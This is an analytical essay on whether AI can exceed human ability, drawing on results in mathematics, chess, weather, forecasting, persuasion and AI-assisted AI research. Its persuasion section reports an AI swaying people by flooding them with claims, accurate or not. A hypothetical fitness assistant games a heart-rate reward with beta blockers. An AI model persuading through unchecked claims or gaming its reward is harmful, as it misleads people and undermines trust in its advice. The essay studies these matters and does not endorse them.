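Developers have tried to combine learning from people with learning by trial and error. They take a language model trained on human text, give it a problem with a known answer and let it write many attempts. A program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can learn methods that the people who wrote its training text never used.

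Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated another hundred million itself. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether this training gives language models new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after the training, giving each model many attempts at every problem. The table uses invented figures to show how the number of attempts can reverse the ranking.

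| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 3.5% | 45% |
| Average with 100 attempts | 93% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the original models solved more when given many. The researchers concluded that training made the models more reliable at finding solutions already within their reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

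*ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, reported the opposite after much longer training on a wider variety of tasks. On some tasks, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded. The two findings are compatible if short training mainly sharpens existing abilities and longer training can add new ones.

For premise 3 the distinction matters less than it seems, because on long tasks greater reliability amounts to a new ability. If a model gets each step of a 200-step proof right half the time, its chance of finishing is $0.5^{200}$, or about 6 in $10^{61}$. The proof is within its reach in principle, but no feasible amount of computing power would produce it by chance. If training raises the figure for each step to 0.99, the model finishes about 13 per cent of the time. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero could have played any of its winning games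 when its moves were still random, but it had to learn how to find them.

### New results in mathematics and biology

If rewards for checkable answers can take a system past its teachers, we would expect to see it first in mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a test called FrontierMath, whose hardest problems are in Tier 4. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent.

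The later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch released this set in June 2026, in an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't account for much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent would mean the best system had solved only about 9 per cent of the others.

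FrontierMath shows that a system can match specialists in many branches of mathematics at once, which probably no single mathematician could do. But Epoch needs a known answer to score each problem, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the system had gone beyond what mathematicians collectively know. Unsolved problems are a better test of that. Epoch has used a set of 68 open problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved only 2 of them within the budget, but no one had solved any of them before. Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and some have had little attention, so an open problem isn't always one that strong mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

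On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that it said were written by a model it has not made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), reported that the manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

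A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true, because the checker's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument sounds. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, that nobody had already proved it, and that it is worth knowing. If even a few dozen important results pass these checks, it will be very hard to argue that an AI can't surpass the people it imitates in mathematics, because copying alone can't produce a correct proof that nobody has written.

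New results are harder to credit elsewhere, as a dispute in biology shows. Anthropic announced on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The enzyme system may well be real and new to science, but if the group had already told Claude the essential part, Claude was repeating what people knew, as Pearl would expect. Judging how much Claude added would require a record of what it was told and when, because a laboratory experiment can test only whether the enzymes work as described.

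### Where nobody can check the answer

For most important questions, no program can check an answer the way Lean checks a proof. A program can't verify a treatment plan or an economic policy by reading it, for example. Silver and Sutton propose rewarding AI systems for measured results instead, such as a user's sleep and heart rate, a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material. They expect such measures to be plentiful.

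However, plentiful measurements can be a poor guide. A fitness assistant rewarded for lowering users' resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, which slow the heart without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' reports of their satisfaction could correct the reward over time. That would catch some mistakes, but it partly returns to relying on human ratings, and a user may be happy with advice that does harm twenty years later. Real-world results also have many causes. If users sleep better after following the assistant's advice in autumn, the longer nights may be responsible.

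Researchers could still test whether the ceiling holds in such subjects, for example by copying the design of the chess experiment. They could train a system only on diagnoses by medical students, then test it on cases where surgery or an autopsy later revealed the correct diagnosis. They would need to repeat this with junior doctors and then leading specialists, since ChessFormer passed its weaker teachers but not its strongest. If the system's lead over its teachers shrank to nothing with more skilled teachers, that would be good evidence for a ceiling.

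In a more demanding version of Pearl's test, a hospital could give an AI system and a team of epidemiologists the same unpublished records and let each choose the same number of small trials to run. Both would then predict the effects of treatments the hospital had not yet tested, and randomised trials would show whose predictions were closer. Neither side could win by quoting the literature or impressing a judge. The hospital would need a long list of treatments, because with only ten, a system no better than the team would predict better on eight or more by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

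## How far above human performance the measured results reach

No hospital has reported running such a contest, but people have measured machines against humans in chess, weather forecasting, the prediction of world events and persuasion. These tasks range from closed to open. A chess program has all the rules and the position of every piece, while somebody trying to change a stranger's mind has to guess what the stranger believes and what might persuade them. Premise 4 is that better models and planning keep improving results above human performance, so both the size of the machine's lead and its remaining room for improvement matter here.

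### Chess

Chess ratings let us calculate what a lead is worth. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Magnus Carlsen set the highest chess rating any person has reached, 2882, in 2014. The strongest programs are rated around 3600 on computer chess lists. A gap of 700 points gives the program an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-1.75})$, or about 0.98. In 100 games, Carlsen could expect three or four draws and no wins.

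The programs' ratings come from games against other programs rather than against people, so the gap is approximate. But even if it were only 500 rating points, Carlsen would score about 5 points in 100 games.

The best chess programs may be close to perfect play. When two of them start from the normal opening position with plenty of time, nearly every game is a draw, so organisers of computer tournaments now prescribe unbalanced openings to produce more wins. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player couldn't beat a program that never makes a losing mistake. If one program wins two of 100 games against another and draws the rest, it scores 51%, which is worth a lead of only 7 rating points, even if it understands chess much better.

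Draws don't prove that play has reached a ceiling, because two programs can share a weakness that neither can exploit. In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That is a lead of about 100 rating points over a program that no person could hope to beat, although some programmers thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish.

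Carlsen earned his rating playing without computer help. Correspondence players are allowed to consult programs and take days over a move, and most of their top games are also draws. People with the same tools can therefore avoid losing to a chess program, though they rely mostly on those tools.

### Weather

Weather forecasting allows a comparison between a world model written by people and one learned by a machine. Scientists at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts spent decades writing a simulation based on the laws of physics. It runs on supercomputers, and its forecasts were for a long time the most accurate in the world. A learned weather model trains on about forty years of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one.

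In *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2024), Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their model, GenCast, with the European Centre's physics-based system on 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead, up to 15 days. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2 per cent of them. The European Centre put a learned model of its own into daily use in February 2025.

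In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration announced that forecasts from its learned system stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than those from its physics-based one. Physics-based forecasts have gained about a day of useful range per decade, so this improvement equals most of a decade's progress. However, the agency's physics-based system was not the world's best. A hybrid that combined both kinds of forecast outperformed either kind alone on most measures.

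Learned weather models still depend on the physics-based simulations they outperform. They train on a reconstruction of past weather that scientists made by combining measurements with such a simulation. *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (2025) also reported that the European Centre's simulation remained better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. These events are the furthest from the training data, and Richens and Everitt's theorem would lead us to expect a model that hasn't learned the right causes to do poorly on them.

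Chaos limits how much further ahead weather forecasts can reach. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) used physics-based simulations to estimate that starting measurements ten times as accurate would extend the useful range of forecasts, about ten days, by up to five days. Vonich and Hakim challenged this kind of estimate in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). Using GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, they worked backwards from the weather that occurred to find the starting state that would have produced the best forecast. With those starting states, the error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

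Nobody could have made those forecasts in advance, since choosing the starting state required knowing the outcome. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, so much of the original improvement probably came from cancelling out GraphCast's faults. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that very small errors grow much too slowly in Pangu-Weather, so a learned model can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The machine's measured lead is about a day, and the remaining room for improvement could be a few days or a few weeks.

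### World events

Most AI forecasters of world events are language models inside software that has them search the news, divide a question into parts and combine several answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares them with the superforecasters introduced earlier. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the institute's results up to July 2026. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the measured one would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time, so the test doesn't show which is more accurate. It also doesn't show whether systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are more or less accurate than the superforecasters.

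The human data in this comparison are out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at one point in the past. But the institute also acknowledges that its estimate grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

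ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and takes the rest from prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table for the automatically generated questions. The market questions more often concern one-off events that call for judgement, and Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on those too.

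But entrants can see the market price, and copying it would earn a good score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone had beaten the price. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026, 442 did worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it, once Dominus allowed for the lucky results that so many tests would produce. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. Their similar scores may therefore show only that both stayed near the same price.

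The forecasting website Metaculus runs a stricter contest, in which AI systems and people answer the same new questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest of early 2026. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Their opponents were the ten best of 173 bots, chosen by their results on other questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each side's answers into a team forecast and compared the two on 99 questions. If an event happens, and the bots gave it probability $b$ while the professionals gave it $p$, the bots score

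$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{b}{p}\right)$$

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals tied. The table gives the bots' average score in each contest, including the summer results from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column shows what each average would mean for a single event that happened and that the professionals had given an 80 per cent chance.

| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
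|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The professionals' lead in the last two contests was too small to distinguish from luck. In the spring, the plausible range for the bots' true average ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Even the top of that range is equivalent to giving 81.9 per cent where the professionals gave 80, so any lead the bots had was small. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and Wilson reports that four did in the summer.

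The best-known AI victory came in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. The lead was modest two weeks earlier, when the top bot had 660.6 points and the top person 620.6, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Its writer, who works with one of the competing AI companies, calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. A season has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck as well as skill will have helped the winner finish ahead of several hundred entrants.

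Nobody knows how accurate forecasting can get. The researcher Daniel Reeves argues that people are already near the limit, because a study he helped write in 2010 found that prediction markets beat simple statistical formulas by only 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for film takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander answers that these percentages understate how well the markets did. For sports, the market's gain over the formula was half as large as the gain from knowing how good both teams were rather than only which team was at home. Leagues also use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches uncertain, so sport is a poor guide to how predictable elections or wars are. Alexander sees about a 70 per cent chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people. His criticism of the study is convincing, but it shows only that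 the limit could be far above human performance.

Almost all of these questions are about what will happen, which is the level of seeing. A government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if it acted. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. The test was about a year old when he wrote, and the specialists he spoke to still expected top superforecasters to be ahead. Even a good answer to such a question may reflect a common cause of the two events, as with the barometer and the storm.

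### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how many more points the AI moved it.

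| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI, reread their old conversations and saw what it would have written at any point. The best individual human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

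The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones. These results don't show that the AI understood the person it was talking to any better than the debaters did.

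In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since their work depends heavily on talking to people in person.

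Most of the AI's effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not extend to a doctor advising a patient or a friend talking to a friend.

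No one has calculated a ceiling for persuasion, but readers' patience probably limits this method. At 294 words a message, the AI writes about 1,900 words in a conversation of six or seven turns, which take around eight minutes to read. Ten times as many words would take well over an hour. To become much more persuasive, an AI would have to choose better arguments for each person instead of sending more.

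### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Whether these results refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting and persuasion depends on its exact wording. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events. They were most confident of this where the people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They made the same prediction about persuading people to do things that go against their own interests.

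The forecasting half of the prediction has not been refuted so far. Metaculus tested the bots against the right kind of opponent, a team of trained people, and they tied. Winning the Metaculus Cup means beating individuals, which the prediction doesn't clearly rule out if the margin is small. Both contests also mixed geopolitics with questions about business, science and sport, so neither tests the exact claim. But the prediction is much closer to being refuted than it was in mid-2025, when the professionals were comfortably ahead. A few more seasons in which the bots clearly lead on political questions would refute it.

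The persuasion experiments don't meet the wording at all. Participants lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs them only pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated such tests, and objected to an earlier one with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily. A proper test would need people to do something they would regret, so ethics committees are unlikely to approve one. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting, which prevented the debaters from using prepared passages, among the simplest tools for persuasion.

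Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction has held up less well. They named persuasion as an area where "human performance is essentially near that limit", meaning the limit set by chance. But in text conversations with strangers, elite debaters performed well below what a machine could achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much to allow for people's limited patience. Allowing for slow typing as well could save the claim, but we could then no longer use it to predict who wins when the machine types at full speed.

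### Where there is room and where nobody has measured

The human side differs so much between these domains that the leads are not directly comparable.

| Domain | Human side | Machine's lead | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | One person without tools | About 700 rating points | Probably near for the best programs |
| Weather | Organised groups with physics-based simulations | About a day of useful range | Often put at about two weeks, but disputed |
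| World events | A team of ten professionals | None detected | Unknown |
| Persuasion by text | Individual debaters with coaching but no prepared text | 4.1 points out of 100 | Unknown |

Chess left a great deal of room for performance above the best person's, and text persuasion left some. The weather result is impressive in a different way because the machine overtook an institution rather than an individual, but chaos in the atmosphere may keep its lead small. Bots matched human forecasters of world events only in 2026, which is too recent to show whether much better forecasts are possible. These results support premise 4 in two or three domains but don't establish it for most of the domains that matter.

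Researchers chose these domains partly because they are easy to score. A chess game ends within hours, and a forecasting question resolves within months. Business strategy, management, diplomacy and military command have no comparable way to score performance. In these fields decisions are few, each situation is different, and nobody can replay the same events with another person in charge.

Suppose an ordinary manager's big decisions turn out well half the time and an AI's would turn out well 60 per cent of the time. That improvement would be very valuable, but researchers would need about 150 independent decisions to have a good chance of distinguishing it from luck. A company that makes five such decisions a year would take 30 years to reach that number. Pooling decisions from many companies would be quicker, provided that researchers chose at random which companies followed the AI's advice.

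## Whether progress slows around the human level

If human ability were a natural stopping point, machines would improve quickly while far below it and slow down as they got close. Researchers can look for that pattern in tasks where machines have already passed people, and in broad measures of progress, since AI systems now match experts at a growing number of tasks.

### Why progress might slow there

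One reason to expect a slowdown is that systems that depend on human examples have less to gain from them as they catch up with the people who produced them.

Progress might also slow around the human level because humans do the research. In an online discussion of Chalmers's paper, someone imagined Martians building AI. Their progress might slow near the Martian level, as ours might near the human level, even though neither level is special to anyone else.

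However, people don't have to be better than a machine at its task to improve it. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue were far weaker players than Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997. Whether researchers run out of ideas depends on how hard the next improvement is to find, and they could run out when the system is well below or well above human skill at the task. The argument for a slowdown around the human level is stronger where researchers have to judge the system's work themselves, because they may be unable to tell which of two versions is better.

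### From beginner to beyond the best

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped found, published a series of histories in 2020, including *Time for AI to Cross the Human Performance Range in Chess*. The table gives some of the group's estimates.

| Task | Range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than the best person | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than the best person | At least 30 years |
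| Labelling photographs | Untrained person to trained person | About 3 years |
| Detecting eye disease caused by diabetes | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |

AI can take decades to go from beginner to champion level without slowing down near the top. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) reports that chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, a period that includes their victory over the world champion. A beginner and a world champion are roughly 2,000 points apart, so covering that range at this rate takes 40 years. In Go, AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and the much stronger Lee Sedol five months later.

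Progress in labelling photographs didn't pause at the human level either. On the standard test, the best system's error fell from about 16 per cent in 2012 to under 4 per cent in 2015. The usual figure for a trained person, about 5 per cent, comes from a single volunteer who practised on the test's categories.

These histories also count against Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view that the range of human ability is narrow. Chess programs played like beginners in the 1950s and took decades more to match the best human players.

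AI Impacts could measure how long machines took to cross the range of human ability only on tasks where they had finished crossing it. This is a serious problem for anyone using the figures to predict other tasks, because a task where machines had stalled just below the best people would have no crossing time to report. Games and photograph labelling also have exact scores and are easy for programs to practise, and researchers mostly built a separate program for each task.

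Mathematics is a newer case. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in a 2022 tournament superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems achieved one in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof. In about sixteen months, AI went from matching the best school students to helping solve a problem that no mathematician had solved. We don't know how much of the proof Claude could have done without the mathematician.

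Forecasting seems closer to stalling. Bots on Metaculus matched the professional forecasters in spring 2026 but hadn't surpassed them by the summer. Two contests are too few to show that progress has stopped, and if it has, the cause could be that these events can't be predicted much better, rather than anything about human ability.

### An index with no human mark

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability $C$ and each test a difficulty $D$, and assumes that the model's score on the test will be about

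$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $a$ measures how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the results at once, which lets it compare models that took different tests.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 and o1, released in December 2024, at 142.3. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores the model OpenAI released in September 2026 at 167. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before. Progress showed no sign of slowing as the leading systems overtook specialists on many tests.

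The index can't show when a system reaches human level, because its units come from differences between AI models. No person has taken all the tests, and a person's results would vary widely between them. A specialist in one branch of mathematics might solve a problem that most models miss but be unable to start the other problems.

Suppose progress in each subject did slow as AI systems passed people, but they passed people at programming in one year and at biology in another. Rapid gains in biology could offset the slowdown in programming, and the index would keep rising steadily. The trend is therefore good evidence against a slowdown in all subjects at once, but it can't rule out separate slowdowns in different subjects.

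### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks those models can do. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its *time horizon*.

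*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to base its estimate on. METR estimated that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

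Task length does not give a natural threshold at which a model reaches human level, because a programmer who can finish a twelve-hour task can often finish a twelve-day one by working for longer.

In November 2026 METR released results from a new set of tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that called for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check the answers to these tasks, so we would expect human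 limits to matter most there. Models are behind on them, but the results don't show that they have stopped catching up.

AI agents also do worse on real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for a model released in February.

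In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks poorly predicts performance on messy ones, but a success rate that doubles in seven months does not suggest that progress is stopping.

Progress could also slow for reasons unrelated to human ability. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes much of the recent speed of progress to reinforcement learning. If this training uses 1 per cent of a developer's computing power, the developer can increase it tenfold without buying many more computers. Once it uses half, a tenfold increase requires a much larger budget. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. If AI reached expert level at many tasks in the same year, it would be easy to mistake this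 slowdown for a limit near human ability.

### AI that helps to build AI

If people are the reason progress slows, AI could remove the obstacle by doing the research itself. The AI systems doing the research would then improve along with the systems they were building. Most evidence on how far this has gone comes from the companies developing the AI.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much Claude had led. In August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August document was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from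 one of the indicators.

METR then studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

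There are several reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

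Epoch's index showed no comparable acceleration in 2026, perhaps partly because METR had scores for models Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding those scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence, but even if accurate, they would be consistent with an overall doubling. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half.

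Tests of AI-run research suggest that AI does the engineering better than the rest of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

METR also compared AI with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and that each further 1 per cent cost roughly $2,500 of human work. The best AI models found improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent with budgets of up to $10,000. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought about 4 per cent. The models therefore improved a method that people had already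 improved many times, but people were still cheaper at large budgets.

### Harder ideas and slower parts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would continue for long. He disputes the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not provided it.

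Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the United States produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies increased their spending enough to make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject being studied, regardless of who studies it.

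He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. A research programme can have bottlenecks too, such as experiments that take months.

Growth that looks unstoppable often slows. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted the history of world population well and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed long before then.

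These are good objections to an explosion but much weaker objections to passing human level. Thorstad accepts that harder ideas may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Building a system somewhat better than the best experts might need no more than that. Chip makers kept up exponential progress for more than forty years while ideas got harder to find, by adding more researchers and money. AI might supply the extra research labour, so we need to compare how fast that labour grows with how fast the work gets harder.

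### The work that only people can do

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this comparison by modeling AI research as a set of many tasks. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed.

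The tasks that only people can do limit what the whole group can achieve. Even if AI labour were unlimited, research output could be no more than

$$\bar{R} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $L$ is the output of the human researchers without AI, $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do, and $\sigma$ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for $\sigma$. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is $0.5^{-2.56}$, or about 6 times the output of people alone. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times. If we treated Anthropic's 26 per cent as the share of tasks AI could do, the limit would be only about 2.2. That is a rough comparison, because leading a piece of work isn't the same as being able to do it alone, and AI also helps with work that people lead.

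Whether progress slows because people do the research depends on which research tasks still need a person, however good AI is at everything else. A system could program far better than the best programmer and still have to wait for someone to decide which experiment is worth running.

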